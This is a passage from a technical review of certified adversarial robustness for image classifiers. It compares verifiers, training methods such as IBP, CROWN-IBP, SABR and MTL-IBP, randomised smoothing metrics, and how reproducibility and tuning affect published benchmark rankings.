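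| FCNN C | 8 | 9.4 million | 3.6 million | 0 of 19 |

Neuron counts do not explain the results. FCNN C has about as many neurons as CNN A, but no verifier certified anything on the attack-trained FCNN C, while three verifiers certified 8% on the attack-trained CNN A. FCNN C has twice as many layers and ten times as many connections, and its intervals start out tens of thousands of times wider. Any of these would account for the difference, but all three put the seven architectures in almost the same order, so the study cannot show which matters most. Finding out would require networks whose width and depth vary independently.

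The step from CNN B to CNN C comes closest to such a test. It doubles the number of channels in every convolution and adds one fully connected layer. On the CROWN-IBP-trained versions, DeepPoly falls from 20% to 7%, AI² from 20% to 14% and the mixed-integer solver from 36% to 0%, while IBP rises from 35% to 38% and CROWN-IBP from 31% to 32%. So a change mostly in width lowered the results of the verifiers that need more computation, but not those of the two that need the least.

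### Larger networks and newer verifiers

The benchmark's two complete verifiers, AI² and a mixed-integer solver, are early designs, and its 17 methods do not include α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB or PRIMA. Its zeros are therefore not the limits of verification today. From the published literature, Li and colleagues separately estimate that complete verifiers, above all those based on branch and bound, can verify networks of up to 100,000 neurons within several minutes if the networks were trained to be easier to verify. Otherwise they put the limit at about 10,000 neurons and roughly six layers, the size of a small CIFAR-10 network or a large MNIST one. By their account, multi-neuron relaxations can also reach about 100,000 neurons, more efficiently than complete verifiers, and linear relaxations have certified residual networks of that size on Tiny ImageNet. IBP is fast enough even for ImageNet networks,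 but its bounds on them are too loose to certify anything.

These limits describe what a method can process, but not the radius or the share of images it certifies. A method can handle a network and still score very low on it. CNN A is within the stated limits for a network without special training, yet the older verifiers in the benchmark certified only 8 of its 34 attack-surviving images at 8/255. A newer verifier would probably do better, but the neuron count doesn't show how much better.

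The mixed-integer results show that neuron count can be a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, a solver with an hour per problem left 18% of images undecided on an adversarially trained MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons, at a radius of 0.1. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, a solver with one minute per image certified 36% on the CROWN-IBP-trained CNN B, which has more than 31,000 neurons, and at most another 3% could have been robust. The datasets and radii differ, but it is hard to explain why the solver left fewer images undecided on a network about 150 times larger unless training had left most of that network's neurons stable.

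## What happens as the perturbation grows

Verification becomes harder as the perturbation radius or the network grows. On the same network, a verifier that reaches a verdict on almost every image at one radius may reach one on almost none at two or three times that radius.

### More unstable neurons and larger triangles

The effect is easiest to calculate for a neuron in the first hidden layer. Let z₀ be its input for the unperturbed image and s the sum of the absolute values of its weights. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, its exact limits are z₀ − sε and z₀ + sε, so it becomes unstable once ε exceeds t = |z₀|/s. From then on, the largest error of the triangle around it is

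$$\frac{-ul}{u-l}=\frac{s}{2}\left(\varepsilon-\frac{t^2}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Suppose a layer has 100 such neurons, all with s = 1 and with thresholds t spread evenly between 0 and 20/255.

| Radius | Unstable neurons | Sum of the largest triangle errors | On/off combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 10 | 0.03 | 1,024 |
| 4/255 | 20 | 0.10 | 1 million |
| 8/255 | 40 | 0.42 | 1.1 × 10¹² |

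Quadrupling the radius quadruples the number of unstable neurons and multiplies the total error by 16. The number of combinations a complete verifier must check in the worst case rises a billionfold. The true margin also shrinks as the ball grows, which leaves less room for the increased error. In deeper layers, the looser bounds from earlier layers increase the error further.

In Salman and colleagues' mixed-integer results on normally trained MNIST networks, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy grew quickly, from 3 points at a radius of 0.02 to 28 points at 0.03 and 41 points at 0.05. The gap must eventually shrink, because at a large enough radius the attack succeeds on every image and both accuracies are zero. Verification is therefore hardest at intermediate radii, where attacks and proofs both often fail.

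### What certified training gives up at a larger radius

Certified training can keep the bounds tight at a large radius, but it has to change the network more. For the neuron above to stay stable, |z₀| must be at least sε. At four times the radius, training must push z₀ four times as far from zero or cut the weights to a quarter. Smaller weights make the network less sensitive to perturbations, but also to the differences between classes. Neurons that are always off also satisfy the condition, and Shi and colleagues found that IBP training tends to produce them, which reduces the network's capacity.

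AD-CERT, a training method from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, makes this cost measurable. It first trains a teacher network adversarially, then trains a student with the same architecture to give attacked images the class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean ones. An IBP loss keeps the student's bounds tight. The results are for CIFAR-10.

| Radius (ℓ∞) | Network | Natural (%) | Under attack (%) | Certified (%) |
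|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | teacher | 88.67 | 72.41 | ≈ 0 |
| 2/255 | student | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| 8/255 | teacher | 73.55 | 41.99 | ≈ 0 |
| 8/255 | student | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

Making the network certifiable lowered its natural accuracy by 9.5 points at 2/255 and by 19.9 points at 8/255. The gap between the student's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy, however, is 3.3 points at the smaller radius and only 0.9 points at the larger one. A perfect verifier could therefore add less than a point to the certified accuracy at 8/255, where the trained network limits the score and the verifier's looseness no longer does.

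The best training bound also depends on the radius. Kaulen and colleagues tuned how far CROWN-IBP training shifts from its tighter bound to plain IBP by the end. On CIFAR-10, keeping more of the tighter bound works better at 2/255, while an almost complete shift to IBP is essential at 8/255. Jovanović and colleagues similarly found on MNIST that tighter relaxations can train better networks than IBP at small radii but not at large ones.

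### Robustness curves and where they cross

A robustness curve gives a classifier's robustness at every radius instead of one. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, define it as

$$R(\varepsilon)=\Pr\big[\text{some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon \text{ has } f(x')\neq y\big]$$

where f is the classifier, x a random input with true label y, and d the distance. R(0) is the ordinary error rate, and 1 − R(ε) is the true robust accuracy at radius ε. The curve can only rise with ε, since a larger ball contains every smaller one.

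The robust error curves of two classifiers may cross any number of times. In Risse and colleagues' toy example, one classifier has a robust error of 0 at radius ε and 1 at 2ε, while another has an error of 0.5 at both, so the choice of radius can make either one look much better. They also prove that for any two disjoint sets of radii, there are data and two classifiers such that the first is better at every radius in one set and the second is better at every radius in the other.

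Despite this, most papers they examined reported little of the curve. Of 22 publications on adversarial robustness at three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for a single radius, five for a few radii, and five for many. Three of the last five were about randomised smoothing, which produces a separate radius for each image and so gives the whole curve without extra work.

The next table gives accuracies under attack, converted from Risse and colleagues' CIFAR-10 errors. All the networks have two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Margin regularisation is a training penalty that pushes decision boundaries away from the training images.

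| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Certified (Wong and Kolter) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation of 1/255 and last at 8/255. These rankings come from attack results, which overestimate robustness, possibly by more for some networks than for others.

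Certified curves cross as well. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists published results for two 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, built from the AOL and SLL layers.

| ℓ2 radius | 0 (natural) | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 136 million parameters | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL, 236 million parameters | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |

SLL leads at the two smaller radii and AOL at the two larger ones. Linear interpolation between the points puts the crossover at about 55/255. If a paper reported only one radius, SLL would rank above AOL at 36/255, the radius at which Prach and colleagues compared their seven layers, and below AOL at 108/255.

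Researchers often train a separate network for each radius, so a table with one column per radius does not always show how a single network's accuracy changes as the perturbation grows. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) compares its Lipschitz network, BRONet-L, with networks trained by SABR. Under ℓ∞ attack, BRONet-L scores 68.8% at 2/255 and SABR 65.8%, but at 8/255 BRONet-L falls to 21.0% while SABR scores 35.7%. Both BRONet-L figures come from one network with ℓ2 certificates, but the SABR figures come from two, one trained for each radius. The SABR network for 8/255 has a natural accuracy of only 52.0%, against 79.5% for the one for 2/255.

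### Who leads at 2/255 and at 8/255

The ranking of whole families of methods also depends on the radius. The 2022 figures below come from Li and colleagues' leaderboard. The 2026 figures, which cover only deterministic methods, come from the comparison published with AD-CERT. All are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ perturbations, usually from a separate network for each radius.

| Family | 2/255, 2022 | 2/255, 2026 | 8/255, 2022 | 8/255, 2026 |
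|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 68.2% | – | not in top five | – |
| Ordinary networks with certified training | 60.5% | 65.08% | 34.97% | 35.84% |
| 1-Lipschitz networks for ℓ∞ | 54.12% | 56.94% | 40.06% | 40.39% |

In 2022, the 1-Lipschitz design that ranked first at a perturbation of 8/255 ranked fourth at 2/255, 14 points behind the best smoothed classifier. Among the deterministic methods compared in 2026, AD-CERT leads at 2/255, and SortNet, another 1-Lipschitz design, leads at 8/255.

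AD-CERT's lead at 2/255 is small. CC-DIST, which also learns from an adversarially trained teacher, reaches 64.60%, and Kaulen and colleagues improved SABR's earlier results by more than a point by tuning it better. All three methods train ReLU networks with IBP, so this family clearly leads the deterministic methods at this radius, although the order within it is uncertain. The smoothed classifier's 68.2% from 2022 is higher than AD-CERT's result, but its certificates are only probabilistic.

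Progress has been much faster at the small radius. Between the two comparisons, the best result for ordinary networks with certified training rose by 4.6 points at 2/255 and by 0.9 points at 8/255. AD-CERT leads plain IBP by 9 points at the smaller radius and by about half a point at the larger one. Kaulen and colleagues also conclude that certified training at larger radii has improved only marginally since IBP was introduced. In their experiments, all the best trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy at 2/255 came from SABR and MTL-IBP, while at 8/255 some also came from IBP and CROWN-IBP.

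Differences in natural accuracy may explain why the order reverses. At 2/255, SortNet scores 67.7% on unperturbed images and AD-CERT scores 79.2%, so SortNet's special architecture seems to reduce accuracy a lot. At 8/255, SortNet scores 54.8% and AD-CERT 53.7%, because IBP training has constrained the ordinary network so heavily that it has lost its advantage. SortNet is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, so it has no unstable neurons to bound. Its prediction is certified if the true class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than 2ε, or 0.063 at 8/255.

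Smoothing has a different difficulty, because a certificate at 8/255 needs noise four times as strong as one at 2/255.

### Training for one radius and testing at another

The radius in a results table is the one used for testing, and the training radius may be larger. Kaulen and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the ratio of training radius to test radius. For SABR, a ratio above 1 strongly affected the balance between natural and certified accuracy on every benchmark they analysed. For IBP, larger training radii gave higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255. SABR and MTL-IBP also have a setting for the radius of the attack used during training.

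Training at a larger radius is legitimate, since the certificate depends only on the final weights. But two methods in the same column may have used different training radii, which may explain part of the difference between their scores.

Training for a larger perturbation than needed can also lower certified accuracy. Every certificate at 8/255 also holds at 2/255, so the AD-CERT student trained for 8/255 is certifiably robust at 2/255 on at least 35.84% of images. But its certified accuracy cannot exceed its natural accuracy of 53.69%, which is more than 11 points below the student trained for 2/255.

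Training can also fit the tested radius too closely. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, Risse and colleagues found that the robustness curves of networks trained for a radius of 0.1 changed slope at about that radius. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries just far enough to pass the test. Detecting this would require results at slightly larger radii as well as at 0.1.

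### Equal noise or equal natural accuracy

Papers on randomised smoothing usually compare training methods at the same noise level σ. This can be unfair because σ, unlike the radius, is a setting of the classifier. It trades natural accuracy for larger certificates, and the balance between the two can differ greatly between training methods at the same σ.

Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, propose choosing a natural accuracy, then running each method at the noise levels that give it the best robustness at that accuracy. They also question the custom of using the same noise level σ for training and certification. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The average certified radius is the mean ℓ2 radius over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero. Consistency regularisation penalises predictions that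 change with the noise.

| Training | Training σ | Certification σ | Natural accuracy | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 45.90% | 0.492 |
| Plain noise | 1.00 | 0.80 | 47.00% | 0.531 |
| Consistency regularisation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 74.41% | 0.545 |
| Consistency regularisation | 0.25 | 0.30 | 72.81% | 0.584 |

In the first pair, less noise at certification improved both measures for the same trained network, so the customary setting was a poor one. In the second pair, more noise raised the average radius but lowered natural accuracy by 1.6 points. When training methods are compared at equal noise, a gain attributed to one may therefore be one that the other could have achieved by changing σ. Comparing at equal natural accuracy removes this problem, but Nandi and colleagues still summarise robustness by an average radius, which hides the shape of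 the curve.

### The case against the average certified radius

The average certified radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so very different curves can have the same average. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports two smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10 that both have an average of 0.562. One uses CAT-RS, which treats easy and hard images differently during training, with σ = 0.25. The other uses plain training on noisy images with σ = 0.5.

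| ℓ2 radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-RS, σ = 0.25 | 76.3% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 48.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain noise, σ = 0.5 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 34.0% | 23.7% | 9.4% |

The average does not show that the first classifier is 14 points better at a radius of 0.75 but cannot certify any input at 1.0, where its noise is too weak.

Sun and colleagues mainly object that the average favors improvements on easy images over improvements on hard ones. The certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), rises very steeply as p_A, the winning class's share of the vote, approaches 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image increases its radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. On a hard image, p_A would have to rise from 0 to 0.76 to add as much to the average, and an increase that stays below 0.5 adds nothing.

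In the extreme case, a classifier that ignores its input can score well. Sun and colleagues set σ = 1 and compare two classifiers on a dataset with two equally common classes. One always predicts the first class, so it is right on half the images, with p_A = 1. The other is right on every image, with p_A = 0.9. The result depends on the number of noisy copies per image.

| Noisy copies | Always the same class | p_A = 0.9 on every image |
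|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Above 200 copies, the constant classifier always has a larger average radius than the useful one. With the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier averages about 1.9, while the useful one stays below 1.3. The paper proves that a constant classifier can reach any average radius with enough copies.

The average certified radius has been influential. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on smoothing published at major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them modified the base model and claimed the best results to date, and eight of those ten reported this metric. Seven of those eight claimed the best results without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

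The researchers tested whether a focus on easy images could explain the reported progress by adding that focus to plain noise training. Partway through training, their method discards images with a low p_A. It then shows the network images with larger certified radii more often, and replaces random noise with noise of the same length generated by an attack to cause errors. On CIFAR-10, this gave the highest average radius at all three noise levels, including 0.844 at σ = 1.0, compared with 0.815 for CAT-RS. On ImageNet, it recovered between 85% and 97% of the best earlier method's gain over plain training.

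The improvement varied with the radius. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 23.7% with plain training to 38.9%, but accuracy at radius 0 fell from 68.7% to 59.3%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that both their method and earlier ones made real progress at large radii.

Their ablation results complicate the explanation that methods gain by sacrificing hard images. At σ = 0.25, discarding hard images raised the average radius from 0.486 to 0.515 and left accuracy at radius 0 almost unchanged, from 81.3% to 81.2%. The attack-chosen noise alone raised the average radius to 0.537 but lowered accuracy at radius 0 to 76.7%. At this noise level, most of the accuracy loss at small radii therefore seems to come from the stronger noise, and little from discarding hard images.

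Nandi and colleagues justified using the average on the grounds that it counts misclassified images as zero and so also reflects natural accuracy. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) offers some support for this, as it found that the average rises with σ up to a point between 0.5 and 1.0 and then falls. Plain noise training follows the same pattern in Sun and colleagues' results, with averages of 0.486, 0.562 and 0.534 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. But for CAT-RS the average keeps rising, from 0.562 to 0.757 and 0.815, while accuracy at radius 0 drops from 76.3% to 62.3% and 43.2%. The average therefore favours a classifier that is wrong on more than half the images, even though it counts those images as zero.

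Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. Hong and colleagues use the area under that combined curve as a score. This score does not depend on a single σ, but it is still one number, and it describes a set of classifiers. With plain noise training, the best accuracy at radius 0 comes from σ = 0.25 and the best at radius 1.0 from σ = 1.0, so no single classifier achieves both.

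Sun and colleagues suggest publishing the distribution of p_A over the test set when the number of noisy copies may vary. One classifier is then clearly better than another with the same σ only if, for every threshold between 0.5 and 1, more of its images have a p_A above that threshold. Neither CAT-RS nor plain noise training meets this standard at σ = 0.5, because plain training certifies more images at radii of 0 and 0.25, while CAT-RS certifies more at radii of 0.5 and above.

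## Comparing methods when code is missing or tuning is unequal

Comparing methods requires a score for each one. If a method's code is public and still runs, getting its score mostly takes computing time. Otherwise, researchers can copy the number from the original paper, reimplement the method from its description or leave it out, and each choice can change the ranking. Unequal tuning can also distort a comparison, even when every method runs in one code base.

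### Copying a number or leaving the method out

Researchers often copy numbers from earlier papers because certification takes a long time. Mao and colleagues needed about 75 hours to certify one CIFAR-10 network trained with MTL-IBP at radius 2/255. But a copied number may come from a different verifier. The table gives the certified accuracy of four of Mao and colleagues' networks at that radius with three verifiers.

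| Training | IBP | CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB (complete) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

The published scores for this setting are 52.85% for IBP training and 63.24% for MTL-IBP. The MTL-IBP score comes from a complete verifier and the IBP score probably comes from IBP itself, since the leaderboard of Li and colleagues lists interval bounds as the verifier for the same paper's results at 8/255 and on MNIST. In the table, switching from IBP to a complete verifier raises the IBP-trained network's score by 1.8 points. Unequal verifiers may therefore account for about 1.8 points of MTL-IBP's published 10.4-point lead.

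The choice between two strong complete verifiers matters far less. MN-BaB and OVAL, both branch-and-bound verifiers, disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at a perturbation radius of 2/255.

Published scores also tend to be higher than a method's average result. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers trained each network with three random seeds and reported the best result. If results follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. In Mao and colleagues' repeated runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the standard deviation of certified accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 points depending on the method, so reporting the best of three would raise a score by roughly 0.15 to 0.5 points. Two published scores may both include this increase, but a new method's score from a single run would not.

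Copying published results can also introduce errors. For SABR on MNIST at radius 0.3, Mao and colleagues quote a published certified accuracy of 93.40%, while Kaulen and colleagues quote 92.98% for what should be the same network, with the same natural accuracy. Both papers also give 92.98% for CROWN-IBP, so Kaulen and colleagues probably copied the SABR figure from a neighbouring row by mistake. The discrepancy matters because they report 93.43% for their own SABR network, which is about half a point above 92.98% but practically equal to 93.40%.

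A larger discrepancy concerns the earlier benchmark by Li and colleagues, which Mao and colleagues call outdated. They note that its best certified accuracies are 89% on MNIST at 0.3 and 51% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while recent methods exceed 93% and 62%. But the leaderboard in Li and colleagues' study lists 93.20% for MNIST and, for CIFAR-10, 60.5% with a deterministic certificate and 68.2% with a probabilistic one.

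The most likely explanation is that the study contains two kinds of results. Li and colleagues compiled the leaderboard from published papers and separately ran methods in their own toolbox. The figures of 89% and 51% may come from those runs, although Mao and colleagues do not say so. If the leaderboard is used as the baseline, progress on MNIST since 2022 is less than one point instead of more than four.

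The comparison with randomised smoothing has a similar weakness. Mao and colleagues concluded that deterministic methods dominate under ℓ∞ perturbations after copying the results of one recent smoothing method, whose best certified accuracy at 2/255 is 51.98%. However, the 68.2% on the older leaderboard is higher than any score in their benchmark at that radius. Their conclusion is much better supported at 8/255, where the smoothing method reaches only 14.57%, against 35.41% for MTL-IBP.

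Leaving a method out avoids these errors, but the benchmark may then miss the best method. Mao and colleagues restricted their benchmark to IBP-based training because such methods had surpassed all others in the literature, so published scores determined which methods got a fair retest. The six methods they trained do not include the one behind the leaderboard's 60.5%, which applies a relaxation to only some of the network's layers, although its published score is higher than their retested scores for IBP and CROWN-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues omitted TAPS and STAPS, even though STAPS had come within 0.2 points of first place in the earlier benchmark at 2/255.

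### Rewriting until the score matches

Li and colleagues used the original code in their toolbox wherever its developers had released it. Otherwise they wrote their own version and optimised it until it matched the reported performance.

Checking that a reimplementation reproduces the published score is a sensible way to catch errors, because a program that omits a step or computes a bound wrongly is unlikely to match that score by accident. But a match does not show whether the original researchers tuned the method well. If the published score is three points below what the method can achieve, a faithful reimplementation will also be three points too low.

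IBP training on MNIST at radius 0.3 shows how tuning can change a ranking. The published certified accuracy is 93.10%. With the same settings, the reimplementation by Mao and colleagues reached 93.18%, close to the published figure. After further tuning it reached 93.80%, which is higher than the 93.62% published for MTL-IBP. Without that tuning, MTL-IBP would have ranked 0.44 points above IBP, even though better tuning of the older method was enough to close the gap.

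Matching the original experiment also doesn't show that a rewrite will work on other networks. It may reproduce a result on a small network and still run out of memory on a large one. Li and colleagues went on to run the verifiers on seven architectures of their own, which mostly had no published scores to match.

Kaulen and colleagues checked their own code in a similar way. They used CTRAIN, an open-source library that implements the main certified-training methods, to retrain networks with the settings from earlier papers and see whether the scores matched. The figures below are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 from incomplete verifiers.

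| Method | Radius | Published | CTRAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 52.85% | 53.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 51.35% | 50.09% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 34.97% | 33.63% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 34.64% | 32.33% |

They call the differences negligible, but this seems too generous at 8/255, where CTRAIN falls short by 1.3 and 2.3 points. Elsewhere in the study, they treat differences of more than half a point as significant. We can learn little about SABR from this check, because the published score comes from a complete verifier and the CTRAIN score from an incomplete one. At 2/255, the published score is 62.84% and the CTRAIN score is 46.29%, and the difference in verifiers could explain most of that gap.

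CTRAIN gives lower scores with the same settings, so its code is unlikely to explain the improvements that Kaulen and colleagues later report. The lower scores could, however, help explain why those improvements are so small at 8/255.

### Faults that only the code reveals

Some differences between implementations never appear in the papers. Mao and colleagues found two such faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which takes its means and variances from the current batch of training images and keeps running averages of both for later use.

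One fault occurs when a batch does not fit into memory. Programs then commonly split it into parts, compute a gradient for each and add the gradients before changing the weights. The earlier code normalised each part by its own mean and variance. If a batch of 128 images is split four ways, each part's statistics come from only 32 images and are noisier, so the result differs from training on the full batch. Mao and colleagues instead compute the statistics over the whole batch first. This requires an additional pass through the network, which takes little compute compared with the rest of certified training.

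The other fault affects training that combines an ordinary loss with a robust one. The code computed the ordinary loss with the statistics of the current batch, but ran the attack and computed the robust loss with the running averages, so the two losses were computed for slightly different networks. Setting the statistics once per batch removes the inconsistency and lets the two losses be combined with adjustable weights.

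The second repair did not help all methods equally. Mao and colleagues trained networks with six methods in five settings, and in seven of the 30 cases they chose to mix the ordinary loss with the robust loss. All seven used SABR, TAPS, STAPS or MTL-IBP. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, they always put the full weight on the robust loss.

In their view, other researchers could have found these faults only by reading the implementations carefully, which few have time to do. This is a problem for rewrites, because someone working from the paper alone might implement batch normalisation correctly, fail to match the published score and then adjust something else until it matches.

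It is hard to determine how much the faults lowered the results. Mao and colleagues argue that nobody can separate the effect of the repair from that of tuning, because the repair makes new settings available. In the MNIST example above, the new code with the old settings gained only 0.08 points.

They also ran their own tuned settings in both their code and an earlier code base, using a smaller five-layer network on MNIST. Results in their code were better by 1.0 points for MTL-IBP, 1.8 for SABR and 11.1 for IBP. But they had tuned those settings in their own code on a larger network, so the 11-point gap for IBP seems more likely to come from settings that did not transfer than from batch normalisation. Kaulen and colleagues kept the earlier papers' treatment of batch normalisation and still beat the benchmark in most cases, which also suggests that the faults were not decisive.

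### Six methods retested

With the faults repaired, Mao and colleagues used all six methods to train networks with the same seven-layer architecture, CNN7, and certified the networks with the same verifiers. They ran IBP and CROWN-IBP first and used MN-BaB only for images that neither could certify.

They had noticed that networks trained with published settings often overfit, doing much better on training images than on new ones. To reduce this, they added a penalty on the size of the network's weights and tried about six strengths for it. They also tried four weightings of the robust loss and several values for most of the settings specific to each method.

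Certified accuracy rose above the published score in 26 of the 30 cases. The older methods often gained most. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP and CROWN-IBP each improved by 3.1 points, and MTL-IBP by 1.2. The table shows MTL-IBP's lead over IBP, in percentage points of certified accuracy, as published, in the benchmark's main results, and as the difference between averages over three seeds.

| Setting | Published | Retested | Average of three seeds |
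|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 | 7.62 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the advantage of recent methods drops significantly once the baselines receive fair treatment. In the three settings where the published advantage was about half a point, equal treatment does remove most of it, and on MNIST at 0.3 nothing is left after averaging. But in the other two settings, MTL-IBP keeps at least four fifths of its lead. Poor tuning of IBP cannot explain a gap of eight points, at least within the tuning range that the benchmark covered.

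Of the four scores that fell, three fell by less than 0.3 points, which is within or close to the normal variation between runs. The fourth, CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, fell from 33.38% to 32.59%. Three seeds averaged 32.49% with a standard deviation of 0.18, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A more likely cause is that Mao and colleagues used CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, the shortcut that bounds the loss directly. Kaulen and colleagues turned loss fusion off on CIFAR-10 because the results were generally better without it, and reached 34.78%. Their network also had different training settings, so loss fusion may account for only part of the difference. Still, the careful, systematic search by Mao and colleagues left the method two points below what it could achieve.

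Averaging over seeds also weakens some of the other gains. Mao and colleagues write that their improvements exceed three standard deviations in most cases, but by their own figures this holds in 15 of 30. None of those 15 is at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where four of the six averages are below the published scores. Some of that shortfall is expected because the published scores were the best of three.

### Natural accuracy as the price of a better score

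A network with higher certified accuracy can have lower natural accuracy, so which network is better depends on how much a user values each. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the retested MTL-IBP network has a higher certified accuracy than the published one (64.41% versus 63.24%) but a lower natural accuracy (78.82% versus 80.11%).

Kaulen and colleagues argue that the benchmark tuned each method for one trade-off, which often favoured certified accuracy and gave up a lot of natural accuracy on some datasets. The results at 2/255 support this argument, as natural accuracy fell for five of the six methods, including by 2.7 points for STAPS and 3.9 for CROWN-IBP. But it rose in 16 of the 30 cases overall. Mao and colleagues say they aimed to maximise certified accuracy and regarded any gain in natural accuracy as a bonus.

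The alternative is to compare Pareto fronts. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. A method's Pareto front is the set of networks trained with it that no other such network dominates. In the MTL-IBP example, neither network dominates the other, so both could belong to the front. A third network with 81% and 65% would dominate both and remove them from the front.

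### Searching for the front

Finding a front requires many training runs, so Kaulen and colleagues automated the search with Bayesian optimisation. For each method and dataset, the program first trains a network with each of ten random combinations of settings. It then fits one statistical model to predict natural accuracy and another to predict certified accuracy. Both models also estimate the uncertainty of their predictions.

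The program then picks the combination with the largest expected gain in hypervolume, which for two accuracies is the area of all accuracy pairs that at least one network found so far matches or beats. It trains a network with that combination, updates the models, and repeats until it has tried 100 combinations. The researchers ran this search with three seeds and merged the results, for 300 trials in total. They also set minimum accuracies, such as 60% natural and 40% certified at 2/255, so the search would not waste time on networks of little interest.

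Complete verification of 300 networks would have been far too slow, so the search used a faster proxy, the share of images certified by IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN. The researchers then ran the complete verifier α,β-CROWN only on networks on the resulting front, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. If a front had more than five networks, they grouped those with nearly identical scores and verified one from each group.

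The method works only if the proxy ranks networks in roughly the same order as complete verification does. Kaulen and colleagues checked this with rank correlations, for which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average over 12 combinations of method and setting was 0.76. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the correlations were between 0.84 and 1. The correlation was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255 and 0.39 for SABR on Tiny ImageNet. One of the perfect correlations came from two networks, which could only have produced 1 or −1.

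The low value for MTL-IBP is unsurprising given that, in the earlier table, CROWN-IBP certified 23% of images on such a network and MN-BaB certified 64%. CROWN is tighter than CROWN-IBP, but a proxy that misses many certifiable images can easily misrank two networks. It may also have rejected excellent networks early in the search, which would not appear in the correlations because they cover only networks that reached the front. This risk is greatest for MTL-IBP and SABR at small radii. They already lead there, so a better proxy would probably have extended their lead.

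### What the fronts contain

To compare their results with earlier ones, Kaulen and colleagues picked networks from each front that perform well against the benchmark's networks. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Setting | Method | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
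| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
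| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

The newer network dominates the older one in 10 of the 12 rows, all except SABR and MTL-IBP at 8/255. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 is in natural accuracy, which supports the complaint that the benchmark's networks had lower natural accuracy than necessary.

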